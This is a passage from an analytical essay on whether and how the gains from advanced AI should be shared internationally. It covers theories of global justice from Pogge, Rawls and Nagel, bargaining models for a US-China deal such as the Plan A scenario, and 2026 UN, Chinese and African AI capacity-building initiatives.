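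*An Egalitarian Law of Peoples* (Pogge, 1994) turns a similar idea into a tax, which could also be called a resources dividend. Each country would keep control of its resources but pay tax on what it extracted and on its pollution. Pogge compares humanity's position to that of a minority shareholder, who receives part of the profits but has no control. The money would go to the governments of the poorest countries, according to population and income per person. If a government stole the money, aid agencies could spend it in that country instead, or it could go to another country.

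Pogge suggested raising up to 1% of world output, then about $270 billion a year. A tax of $2 on each barrel of oil would have raised about a sixth of this and added roughly five cents to the price of a gallon of petrol. World output is now above $110 trillion, so 1% would be more than $1.1 trillion.

In *On Global Justice* (2012), the Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse argues that all people own the Earth in common, because everyone needs its resources and spaces to live, no human effort created them, and meeting basic needs matters morally. On his view, each person has equal status as a co-owner, including the opportunity to meet basic needs from what everyone owns, but is not entitled to an equal portion. Steiner (2009) goes further in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, arguing that rights to natural resources entitle every person to an unconditional initial sum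 of capital.

Applied to AI on Earth, these theories cover the copper, land and energy that data centres use, but little of the value of the models. A tax on resources might take a great deal from a steelworks and very little from a software company with the same profits. Crooked Timber's *Global justice* (2006) suggests a way to extend them. A generation of Swedes inherits institutions and knowledge that it did not create, just as another country's citizens inherit oil. A world agency could tax the use of this inheritance, as long as it left each generation enough reason to improve things for the next. On this view, inherited knowledge is also a resource, and the present owners of AI companies did not make it.

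Beitz treated the sea and outer space separately because they lie outside every country's borders. Using them would require cooperation, and no country would have a prior claim to the new wealth this created. The case for sharing lunar resources is therefore stronger than the case for sharing oil, since no nation lives on the Moon. But the resource redistribution principle requires only enough sharing to support just institutions and meet basic needs, and a small part of the solar system's resources might provide that. The equal initial claim goes much further because it does not depend on distance, so it would apply even to other galaxies if a few people could take most of them.

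Pogge describes his tax as proportional to the value that goods take "from our planet", which doesn't cover asteroids. But the tax is meant to compensate people who can no longer use what somebody else has taken, and that reason applies to asteroids too. The tax might even be easier to collect in the solar system than on Earth, because few companies would be mining there and telescopes could track their ships. It would be useless for distant stars, because payments would take thousands of years or more to arrive, so people on Earth would need to own some of those stars instead.

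Risse's argument is the hardest to extend to space because it depends on need, and people don't need the Moon to survive as they need the Earth. If food or energy came to depend on industry in space, people would have a claim to enough of its output to meet their needs, but that wouldn't give anyone a claim to a whole galaxy.

Equal shares are also hard to measure. Brown, in *Global Equality of Resources and the Problem of Valuation*, points out that applying the principle requires a way to compare the value of different bundles of resources. Oil and farmland at least have market prices, but no one has ever bought a crater full of ice, and its value depends on what others build nearby.

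### Why full justice might stop at the border

Rawls rejected a global difference principle. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argues that better-off countries have a duty to help burdened societies, whose history and circumstances make it difficult or impossible for them to establish a decent political order. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013), this duty of assistance ends once every society can govern itself decently, even if rich countries remain far richer than others. The help may consist more of advice and training than of money.

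To show why there should be a cut-off, Rawls imagines two countries that start out equally rich. One saves and industrialises, while the other prefers a more leisurely, pastoral life. Decades later the first is twice as rich as the second. Taxing the first country to support the second seems unfair, because both chose freely. Rawls also believed that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and institutions, so even a country with few resources can do well.

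Thomas Nagel goes further in "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005). He argues that a state must justify to each citizen the inequalities its laws produce, because it forces citizens to obey those laws and makes them jointly responsible for them by claiming to act in their name. No international body stands in this relation to individuals, so Nagel concludes that socioeconomic justice does not apply between countries. He still holds that people everywhere have a humanitarian duty to help those who are starving or in similar danger.

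Neither philosopher defends present inequality. *How Demanding Is the Duty of Assistance?* notes that even many of Rawls's critics agree that the duty he proposed would require enough help to end much of global poverty. Rawls also objected to inequalities that keep countries from dealing with each other as equals. On his view, a lead in AI that let one government dictate treaties would be unjust even if nobody were poor.

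### The cosmopolitan replies

Cosmopolitans, who believe that the same basic demands of justice apply to people everywhere, argue that borders affect people's lives far too much. Pogge observes that it hardly matters whether someone is born in Kansas or Iowa, but being born in Mexico rather than the United States matters enormously. If inherited class cannot justify unequal prospects within a country, it is hard to see why inherited nationality can justify them between countries.

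Rawls's example of two countries does not answer this objection, because they start out equally rich and choose their own paths. Real countries started with very different amounts of wealth, and children do not choose their country's savings rate. Rawls's belief about political culture would also become less plausible if income came mainly from owning models and chips, because a well-governed country could then be poor for not having invested in them.

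Pogge has another reply, which uses Rawls's own method. Rawls assumed that the representatives of countries care only about having just institutions at home, and not about wealth beyond what these require. But suppose they care even slightly about wealth, and do not know how rich their country is. Call the weight they give to wealth w, and suppose that its value grows with the logarithm of income, so that each doubling is worth the same. A transfer of 1 from a country with an income of 100 to a country with an income of 10 then has these effects:

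Gain to the poorer country: w × ln(11/10) ≈ 0.095w

Loss to the richer country: w × ln(100/99) ≈ 0.010w

A representative who is equally likely to come from either country should favour the transfer, however small w is, as long as it is above zero. Pogge's argument assumes only that each further unit of income adds less value than the one before, and the logarithm is one example of this. Rawls can still insist that w is zero, but Pogge asks why anyone should believe that a people has no interest at all in its standard of living.

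Others dispute Nagel's claim that only states coerce people in the relevant way. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel argue that a country cannot realistically refuse the rules of the World Trade Organization, because leaving would cut it off from world markets. Arash Abizadeh points out that states use force to keep foreigners out. Defenders of Nagel can reply that these kinds of coercion are weaker than making and enforcing nearly all the laws someone lives under. They do seem weaker, but they may still create some duties of justice. Laura Valentini holds that they create distinct principles, which require more than humanitarian aid but less than full equality. American controls on chip exports might be an example of this weaker coercion, because they limit what people in other countries can build, and those people cannot vote on them.

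Nagel's theory also implies that a single AI project that became something like a world government, as Forethought thinks possible, would owe everyone full justice if it claimed to act for everyone. If it ruled by force and claimed to act for nobody, it might owe them less. It would be perverse if a project could escape the demands of justice by being more openly tyrannical. Critics make the same objection about colonial rule. Nagel answers that even colonial powers claim to rule by more than brute force, since they expect their subjects to uphold a system of law meant to serve them. An AI project might make no such claim, in which case this answer wouldn't apply to it.

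### A minimum, an equal share and a say

People who say that AI should benefit everyone may want everyone to have a minimum, an equal share, or a say in decisions. Pogge also separates political influence from economic shares when he criticises the world order, and he adds equal opportunity as a further concern.

If AI added $10 trillion a year to world income, giving $3 a day to the poorest tenth of humanity, about 820 million people, would cost about $900 billion, or 9% of the gain. Dividing the whole gain equally would give everyone about $1,200 a year, only slightly more than $3 a day. If the gain were a hundred times larger, the same minimum would cost less than 0.1% of it, while equal shares would still take all of it. The choice between a minimum and equal shares therefore matters more as AI makes the world richer.

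The minimum can rise. *Global justice without end?* accepts Rawls's idea of a cut-off but sets it higher, at an adequate standard of living instead of subsistence. If that standard rises with technology, as the argument from human rights allows, the minimum could eventually include things that only rich people have today. This minimum would still allow unlimited inequality above it.

Equal shares are more demanding and require deciding what to equalise. In *Natural Resources*, Armstrong argues that even egalitarians should not simply divide resources equally. Two people with equal shares of the world's minerals may lead very unequal lives if one is disabled or lives where malaria is common. The arguments from luck and from unowned resources support equality as a starting point, while the argument from knowledge supports returns that vary with contribution.

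A guaranteed minimum or an equal share of the benefits does not give people a say in decisions about AI. A ruler could pay everyone the same generous income and still decide everything alone, and voters with equal power could choose to let inventors become very rich. The argument for a say is that these decisions will affect or constrain people who had no part in making them. Giving people a say is also more urgent than paying them, because a vote on whether to build superintelligence is useless once somebody has built it, whereas a government can make up a missed payment later.

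## The case for sharing as a bargain for safety and peace

A government that rejects arguments from justice might still share the gains from AI to get something in return. Other countries might accept inspections, give up dangerous research or stop racing to build more advanced AI in exchange for a large enough share. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* points out that people call for benefit sharing for very different reasons, and the UN's AI Advisory Body appeals to sustainable development and self-determination. Governments that agree about little else could still accept a bargain out of self-interest. But a country with little to offer would receive little under a bargain, however great its needs.

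### What a leading country could buy

A leading country might use sharing to build a coalition for safe AI. Safety rules are costly. If France forbids its companies to train certain models, the business may go to a country that allows them. The United States could compensate allies for such losses, for example by giving them monitored access to its best private models if they pass laws against spreading AI weapons.

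It might also share to protect its lead, so that it has time to be careful. A developer whose nearest rival is a few weeks behind cannot easily stop for six months to test a model. The United States could offer China defensive technology, such as protection against engineered viruses, if China gave up its riskiest research and did not steal American models. It could offer Taiwan money and military protection in return for keeping advanced chips out of rivals' hands. The Marshall Plan worked partly this way, since American aid rebuilt Western Europe after the Second World War and also won the United States allies and markets. But a longer lead makes AI safer only if the leader then slows down, and it may prefer to extend its lead further.

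Money or medicine may be enough to secure small concessions. But a country that gives up its own advanced AI programme gives up a source of power, and will probably want power in return, such as a copy of the leading model or a veto over the training of the next one. The leading country could also offer something in between, such as an older model or one limited to medicine, monitor its use, and keep the ability to cut off access. Each precaution makes sharing safer for the giver but less valuable to the recipient.

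Some proposals rely more on exclusion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would track AI chips and limit the amount of computation in a training run, while preserving access to today's safe AI. In *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a draft treaty article from If Anyone Builds It, the reward for joining is permission to make and own chips under supervision without a hostile response from other members. Countries that stayed out could lose even the ability to rent chips or use models over the internet. Such an agreement would involve little sharing, but it might leave everyone better off if it prevented a disaster.

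### A certain share or a chance of everything

Forethought's essay suggests that the United States commit to sharing power and benefits after it develops superintelligence, and to protecting China's sovereignty. If the two countries could verify compliance, China might let the United States develop superintelligence alone, and slowly, because China would be sure of a fairly good outcome. The essay argues that this would also serve American interests, since 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing.

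On average, the two options give the same amount of pie, so the argument needs some further reason to prefer certainty. Suppose that the gains are worth 1,000 times a country's present wealth, and that a country that loses the race keeps what it has now. If value is linear, meaning that each further unit of resources adds the same amount, the options nearly tie:

Certain share: 0.8 × 1,000 = 800

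Race: 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 1 = 800.2

If resources have diminishing value, each further unit adds less than the one before, as income did in Pogge's argument. On a logarithmic scale, here in base 10, the certain share is clearly better:

Certain share: log(800) ≈ 2.90

Race: 0.8 × log(1,000) + 0.2 × log(1) = 2.40

The argument therefore depends on diminishing value. The same method gives the smallest certain share that a leader should accept instead of racing, which rises with its confidence that it would win:

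| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest share, linear value | Smallest share, diminishing value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 80% | 25% |
| 95% | 95% | 71% |
| 99% | 99% | 93% |

A rival with a 20% chance of winning should accept as little as 0.4% of the whole if it also gets diminishing value from a larger share. Any deal that gave the rival between 0.4% and 75% would then suit both countries. If value instead rose in proportion to each country's share, their minimum demands would add up to slightly more than the whole, so no division would satisfy both.

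Even if both countries value resources linearly, both can gain from a deal that reduces the danger of racing. If racing carried a 10% chance of ruining both countries and a deal removed that risk, the smallest share each would accept would fall by a tenth, leaving about 10% of the gains to divide between them. Abundance can also support the case for sharing, but not for someone who values resources linearly.

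Diminishing value is a reasonable assumption for living standards, because a second house adds less than the first, but it fits security badly. A government that fears invasion may care mostly about being stronger than its neighbour, so an army slightly smaller than the neighbour's can be much worse than one slightly larger. The assumption may also fail for someone who wants as many galaxies as possible to follow one religion, since they may value each additional galaxy as much as the last.

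The example also assumes that the loser of the race keeps its present wealth. For the Chinese Communist Party, defeat might mean the end of its rule, which would be much worse. But *Plan A by AI 2040* raises the possibility that the losers would merely be billionaires while the winners were trillionaires. If the loser still became 100 times richer, the range of acceptable deals would narrow to those that gave the rival between 16% and 37%. Ordinary trade that spreads AI's gains widely would thus make a bargain less urgent but harder to strike.

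### What Plan A offers

The most detailed proposal for such a bargain is Plan A, a scenario that the forecasters at AI Futures Project released in July 2026. *AI 2040*, the announcement, recommends the scenario rather than predicting it. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Under the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that both can inspect. They expect to find 98.5% of them. Stanford HAI counted 17.1 million H100 equivalents worldwide, so the missing 1.5% would be about 250,000. Both countries then allow more capable AI in step with each other, and pause in the mid-2030s when it matches the best human experts.

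The United States and China would also bargain with each other. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work, says the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in compute. Companies everywhere would publish how they train their models, so Chinese developers could catch up. Kokotajlo calls this a serious concession and expects each side to add or remove terms until both can accept the deal.

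Other countries would agree to follow the common rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth that AI creates. They would have some voice, but less than a real vote. Kokotajlo expects most major countries to join this "Consortium" within a year or two, and admits that the authors "handwave" over how much power each would have.

A share of the wealth could be worth a great deal if growth were close to the scenario's. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the scenario, each American's yearly dividend rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. If Americans gave up a fifth of the 2035 dividend, they would keep nearly $1.3 million each, and the other 7.9 billion people would get about $14,000 each, slightly more than today's world output per person. A family in Malawi would notice an extra $14,000 per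 person a year more than most people would notice the difference between $1.6 million and $1.3 million.

Canada and Mongolia would receive special payments. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so that each could easily destroy the other's if the deal collapsed. Under the terms quoted in hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, the hosts would receive money, jobs and a share of the new AI economy. A reader quoted in Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* cannot imagine Canadian voters allowing thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if Canada was chosen because it is an easy target. Zvi thinks this could be settled if the economics worked out.

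Governments that agree about safety could still fail to agree on limits on robots, which may be harder to settle than payments. *Plan A by AI 2040* describes a scenario that allows the United States 80 million robots in 2032, with permits costing about $200,000 each. At that price, the American allowance would be worth $16 trillion. Limits based on population would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to limits based on how many robots each country already had.

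Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, makes a similar objection to the whole deal. Access to American algorithms would attract China but might make the deal unacceptable to Washington, while terms that preserved a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing. If each government cares mainly about its position relative to the other, the wide range of acceptable deals in the logarithmic example may not exist. Plan A itself puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours, and the chance that the agreement would collapse or be badly weakened within ten years at 48%, according to Friedman.

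China may not think it needs a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in models at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, power plants and industrial robots. The best Chinese open-weight model is now only about three months behind the best public American one, which gives China even less reason to worry. One of Plan A's authors replied that the country that is falling behind has more reason to want a deal, so the United States would become more interested if China caught up. By the same reasoning, the best time to agree is while neither country knows who would win.

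### Promises made before superintelligence

Even a deal that everyone likes can fail if nobody trusts the others to keep it. *Freeing Thucydides* draws on the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell to explain why countries go to war when some settlement would almost always be better for both sides. One reason is that states hide information about their strength. Another is the commitment problem. A rising country cannot guarantee that it will keep its promises once it is strong enough to break them, so its declining neighbour may prefer to fight now.

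Superintelligence would make this problem much worse. Today, a country that breaks a treaty risks sanctions, lost trade or war. A country with superintelligence might not need trade and might be safe from attack. In the earlier example, fear of sanctions could not make the leader's promise to share 20% credible, because keeping the promise would cost it 200 times its present wealth, and sanctions that destroyed all of that present wealth would cost it only 1/200 as much.

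The promise is easier to trust because extra wealth is worth less to a country that is already rich. Breaking it would raise the leader's wealth from 800 to 1,000, which adds only 0.10 on the logarithmic scale, compared with the 2.90 it has already gained. Even a modest wish to be honest would be enough for a government to keep its word. But its successors would need that wish too, and a promise about military restraint would be more tempting to break than one about money. Both points would worry a country that had dismantled its AI programme and had nothing left to bargain with.

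One answer is to give things that the giver cannot take back. The giver can cut off internet access to a model in a minute, but money already paid, chips on the recipient's own soil and published research stay with the recipient. Plan A's rule that developers publish their methods is useful for this reason. But a recipient that cheats also keeps what it was given. Critics have raised the same worry about Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology.

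Countries could also proceed in small steps. China might stop its most advanced training but keep its data centres and staff, so that it could restart if the United States broke the agreement. Each side could deposit money that it would forfeit if it cheated. Forethought's essay adds that rivals would probably discover a violation through spying, so they would be playing a repeated game in which each does better by cooperating. This seems right for the early stages, but the argument fails if one successful violation could end the game.

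The vulnerable data centres in Canada and Mongolia are meant to solve this problem. If the deal ended, both sides would lose the compute they had built under it and return roughly to where they began. Friedman objects that a country might strike first in a crisis, or during a false alarm, because it feared losing its data centres. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that nuclear deterrence relies on radar that can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. A country whose economy relied less on AI might even destroy both sides' compute to gain an advantage.

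*Freeing Thucydides* suggests that powerful AI could detect and punish violations of a deal. *Plan A by AI 2040* accepts that this might make the deal more stable over time, but warns that AI enforcement would be weak at the start, when the deal would need it most. Whoever controlled the enforcing AI would also have to be trustworthy, unless both sides could inspect it and neither could change it alone. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks credible commitments not to misuse superintelligence may reduce the risk of war over AI more than anything else, but would be very difficult to create. Reliable lie detection might help leaders prove their intentions, but only those they held when tested.

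The history of arms control gives little reason to expect a treaty to last as long as it is needed. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran little more than two years after it took effect. Plan A cites such cases as a reason to finish the work within a decade or two instead of pausing AI indefinitely.

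### Countries with little to trade

A bargain between the United States and China could leave out everyone else. Astral Codex Ten says that Plan A's offer to other countries "isn't strictly necessary", because none of them can do much with AI. According to the ITU, American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations worldwide use for AI work. A reader of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* concludes that those who hold the power could agree to cut everyone else out.

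This overlooks the leverage of the countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines. Friedman expects these countries to bargain over technology, security guarantees and exemptions. Skilled people are another source of leverage. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But many of the 87 may work in American laboratories, and their home governments cannot simply order them back.

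Almost any country could also offer not to harbour a secret AI project. That promise is worth little while training a dangerous model takes an enormous data centre, but chips and algorithms improve every year. If a university's computers could one day train such a model, a safety agreement would need inspectors nearly everywhere, and even a poor country could ask for something in return for cooperating. Its bargaining position might therefore improve with time, unless the leading AI countries had by then become strong enough to impose inspections by force.

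Paying for restraint rewards those who can do harm. A country that started a reckless AI programme might receive a large payment to stop it, while a peaceful neighbour with no programme received nothing. Other governments might then start their own programmes. Regular payments to every country that follows the rules, whether or not it has ever broken them, would reduce this temptation. But they would cost more, and a purely self-interested leader would have little reason to include countries that pose no threat.

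The value of an offer also depends on how much better it is than what a country could get elsewhere. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) notes that open Chinese models appeal to countries that want more control than a contract with an American provider would give them. As long as such models stay only a few months behind the best, access to an American model adds little. Plan A would largely remove this alternative, because it recommends against publishing the weights of the most advanced models. Part of what other countries received would then replace something they could have had for free. One author says that the plan would still work reasonably well without that restriction, and dropping it would make the offer much better for countries outside the two leaders.

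They would also need some protection after they joined. In the scenario, the Consortium bans training methods that a majority of countries consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that agreements should limit the use of raw power, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure is supposed to do. The author who replied said they had considered more structure and would welcome a better proposal, and that even an unstructured agreement would improve on the present situation. That may be true for the United States and China, which can threaten each other. A small country needs rules more, because it has no other way to collect what it is owed.

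### Sharing with autocracies

A bargain for peace has to include dangerous governments, some of which are dictatorships. Dictators today depend on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to obey. If AI replaced these people, a dictator could stay in power without them, and a share of AI wealth would pay for the replacement. Forethought's essay warns that AI could make existing autocracies more secure. It recommends arguing against building huge American data centres in such countries, but also recommends that the United States find credible ways to promise other countries benefits and respect for their sovereignty. The two recommendations conflict when the country is China. The Carnegie Endowment avoids the conflict by addressing its advice on compute to democracies, but a coalition of democracies cannot end a race with a country outside it.

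Defenders of a bargain can answer that a race might produce something worse. China already has advanced AI, so refusing to share with it would not make it democratic. The winner of a race might become a dictatorship, even if it began as a democracy. Kokotajlo imagines a president and the head of an AI company fighting over who commands an army of superintelligent systems. In a world with several independent governments, some of them oppressive, people would at least have a chance of escape or reform, which they might not have under a single world dictatorship.

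How much sharing strengthens a ruler also depends on what is shared. Cancer drugs and clean energy help people even under a bad government. Chips, unmonitored models and military technology mostly help the government. Payments sent directly to citizens fall in between, since a government could tax or seize them. The autocracy objection is therefore weak against sharing medicine but strong against sharing control of advanced AI.

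The objection is strongest against permanent promises, especially if a deal extended to distant galaxies, where a dictator's successors might rule many times more people than have ever lived. In the discussion under *AI 2040 Plan A*, defenders point to the scenario's rules against slavery and torture, and suggest that people might also have a right to leave. One compares the arrangement to religious toleration, which turned out better than continued religious war, and doubts that dogmatic settlers would keep the same beliefs for thousands of years. A critic replies that believers could ask their AI systems to keep them faithful, and that social pressure might spread the practice. Toleration between countries does not protect the people inside them from this, and a right to leave would help only if they still wanted to use it.

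Governments could limit the damage by making their guarantees temporary, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did with its first agreements. But a ruling party that fears for its survival wants a permanent guarantee. A firmer US commitment to respect China's government would give China more reason to stop racing, but it would also make it harder for anyone to help the Chinese people change that government later.

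## The case for giving countries AI capacity of their own

A country that receives money or access to AI under a bargain still depends on whoever provides it. In January 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer ChatGPT or Claude in Venezuela. If a country's hospitals, banks and tax office ran on a foreign model, losing that model could do more harm than never having had it. Supporters of the fourth view therefore want countries to have compute, skilled people, data and models under their own control. They call this technological self-determination. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines the term as a nation's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs and values, without undue outside influence.

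The argument assumes that skill with AI will decide much of a country's power in the coming decades. If so, the few countries that have it could use it to extract concessions, as oil producers have done with oil. They might even impose new export controls just to offer to lift them. A country that only buys AI would also find it hard to regulate systems it cannot examine. The UN's scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the General Assembly created in 2025, warned in July 2026 that poorer nations may be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they increasingly depend on (The Next Web, 2026).

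### The objection to "sharing"

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, object to the term "benefit sharing" because "sharing" may mirror dependency and calling the profits of AI "benefits" seems to deny their extractive roots. They also expect competition between the United States and China to turn benefit sharing into a contest for influence, much like foreign aid. AI could affect the world order more than aid does, because middle powers supply fewer AI resources than they do aid. A government that dislikes the United States' terms for a loan can ask Japan or Germany, but for the most advanced AI its only alternative may be China.

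Their remedy is for low- and middle-income countries to find out what bargaining power they have and use it together. Their main example is India, which is the largest open market for the big technology companies and the second-largest market for OpenAI. India could therefore demand access to the best models and the means to develop such models at home. This seems realistic for India, but Chad's market is too small to give it the same leverage. Chad would gain only if India bargained on behalf of others, or if Chad joined a regional alliance large enough to have bargaining power.

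The objection is stronger against a yearly grant or a subscription, which makes the recipient dependent, than against a single large payment, which does not and which the recipient could spend on chips and universities. But if the recipient keeps the money abroad, the host government could freeze it when relations worsen, as Western governments did with some $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022.

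### What a country could receive

*Options and Motivations* groups the ways of sharing AI into three approaches: giving countries the resources to develop AI, giving them access to finished models, and giving them part of the money. Money is the most flexible, since recipients can spend it on anything, but moving it across borders raises problems of its own. The other two approaches cover several very different goods:

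| What the country receives | Who can take it away | Main cost | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented compute | The cloud provider or its government | Fees for every hour of use | Someone trains a harmful model, though the provider can monitor use |
| Chips on its own soil | Nobody, unless the chips have a remote lock, but suppliers can withhold replacements | Purchase, power and rapid ageing | Someone trains a harmful model with little outside monitoring |
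| Trained engineers | Foreign employers who hire them | Teaching, and salaries that keep people at home | Some may work on weapons |
| Data | Nobody, once the country has a copy | Collection and cleaning | Loss of privacy |
| Published training methods | Nobody | The developer's lost advantage | More developers race at the frontier |
| A model over the internet | The developer or its government | Fees for use | Misuse, which the developer can try to block |
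| An open-weight model | Nobody, once the country has a copy | Compute to run it | Anyone can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it |

Most of the goods that are hardest to take away from a country are also the hardest to control, so arguments for self-determination often conflict with those for security.

Compute is the most expensive part of AI capacity. Governments could build a shared pool and grant time on it, as European countries did with particle physics equipment at CERN, or they could pay for developers in poor countries to use commercial clouds. Renting avoids a large purchase and lets developers adjust how much they use. Making advanced chips is unrealistic for most countries because it takes enormous capital and expertise, but packaging chips or running data centres is easier to start.

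A country that trains AI researchers may not keep them. In 2022, only about one in five AI researchers trained in India stayed there. When so many leave, money for training achieves little unless there are also good jobs at home.

Low- and middle-income countries can supply data as well as receive it. The largest known training sets contain more than 15 trillion tokens, equivalent to about 128 million books, but very little of this text is in languages such as Wolof or Quechua. The Canadian developer Cohere collected text in dozens of neglected languages for its Aya project and made it public. One proposal is for a public data trust that would license data to developers for a percentage of their revenue, so that the people who supplied the data would earn something from the models.

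Each of these resources is worth little without the others. A university that buys a thousand chips wastes its money if nobody there can use them. Many people also lack internet access. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 37% were online in 2023.

Access to a finished model avoids most of these problems, because the developer has already paid for the research, but the price can still be too high. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year, at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries. Developers could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix does, but customers in rich countries could disguise their location to get the lower price. Governments could also pay part of the cost. The United States already finances exports of its AI, though its Export-Import Bank authorised less than $8 million for this between January 2020 and September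 2023.

### What existed by late 2026

The UN panel published a brief on AI capacity in November. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel thinks countries should choose between using existing systems, adapting open models and building their own based on the problem they want to solve. It considers data the most reusable investment and the one that currently attracts the least money. A good collection of recorded Wolof speech, for example, can help train one model after another, while a chip is out of date within a few years. With local data, an open model and rented compute, a country can adapt a language model at modest cost.

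According to the UN's summary of the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and their safety protections are easier to get around in some of them. Native speakers can write tests that reveal both problems, which is a further reason for local work. The panel also finds documented benefits from AI designed for particular tasks in health and agriculture.

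This advice is good for today's AI but may not hold for advanced AI. The panel still regards the economy-wide productivity gains from frontier models as uncertain. If those gains turn out to be large because AI can do most office work and research, a country whose own AI consists of a crop-disease app and a medical chatbot would have to buy the rest from abroad.

The UN has ambitious plans to pay for AI capacity, but little money. In July 2025 the secretary-general, António Guterres, issued a report that describes voluntary ways to finance it and sorts countries into five levels of AI maturity, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. In a speech published by the United Nations, Guterres then called for a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion, to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in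 developing countries. The largest American technology companies are expected to spend that much on computing clusters in less than two days this year. The fund was still a plan as of July 2026. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports Guterres as saying that the UN would soon propose one.

An older UN fund, the Digital Cooperation Fund, does have donors. It began in 2023, and by March 2026 donors had committed $8.6 million to it, less than 0.3% of the target for the new fund. The older fund does not pay for chips. Its projects, described in the fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026), include support for UN talks on AI governance and a set of safeguards for public digital systems. Nine countries are applying the safeguards, and 16 more have asked for help with them.

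The UN has also started a network through which countries exchange training and expertise. Fourteen countries had nominated institutions for it by the time of a February summit in India, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. They included Brazil, China, Ethiopia, India, Kenya and Vietnam. By July, more than 20 countries had nominated institutions.

China has created a separate intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement there on 16 July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and South Africa are founding members. No Western country signed, according to The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*. Membership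 grew to 37 by August and 38 by November. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. China was the first member to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). WAICO is not yet fully operational, and Xinhua reported no budget for it at the signing or the ratification.

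China itself made the clearest promise, pledging 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars for developing countries over five years. If all the places went to WAICO's other 37 members, each would get about 27 a year. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) cites a Chinese estimate that the members have nearly half of the world's territory and population. Most of them have limited technology, and SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will be genuinely pluralist or will lead its members to adopt Chinese standards. China Economic Net's *New AI initiatives create 'window of opportunity' for developing countries* (2026) quotes Jason Slater of the UN's industrial development agency (UNIDO), who said that UN agencies would be partners, but also that "we will wait and see".

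Africa's largest programme is the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched in Nairobi in February. According to eTrade for all's *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (2026), the aim was to mobilise up to $10 billion and create 40 million jobs by 2035. In October UNDP (2026) described the aim as $1 billion a year for a decade, contributing to 25 million jobs. Even for 25 million jobs, $10 billion is only $400 per job, so most of the jobs would have to come from other investment or from faster growth. The $10 billion is a target, and in October the organisers were still inviting governments, investors and charities to join. They plan to study each country's opportunities, prepare projects and bring investors together, starting with five countries and reaching twenty by the end of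 2027.

The Italian Embassy in Nairobi's *Datapoints and Web stats Nairobi AI Forum* (2026) records a more concrete result of the same forum, an allocation of 1.5 million hours of chip time to 130 African innovators through Amazon, Microsoft and the Italian computing centre Cineca. Each innovator would get about 11,500 hours on average, equal to running one chip for 16 months. This is useful for adapting a small model to a local language. But if the chips are as powerful as Nvidia's H100, all the world's AI chips together could do the work of the entire allocation in about five minutes. The innovators also depend on two American companies and Cineca for access, so the allocation doesn't give them much independence.

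### Whether local data centres keep the income at home

Building a data centre in a country doesn't remove this dependence. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* points out that a domestic firm may fill its data centre with Nvidia chips, use Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud and run OpenAI's models. The country has more AI capacity but not necessarily more control over AI, and most of the AI rents go to the foreign suppliers.

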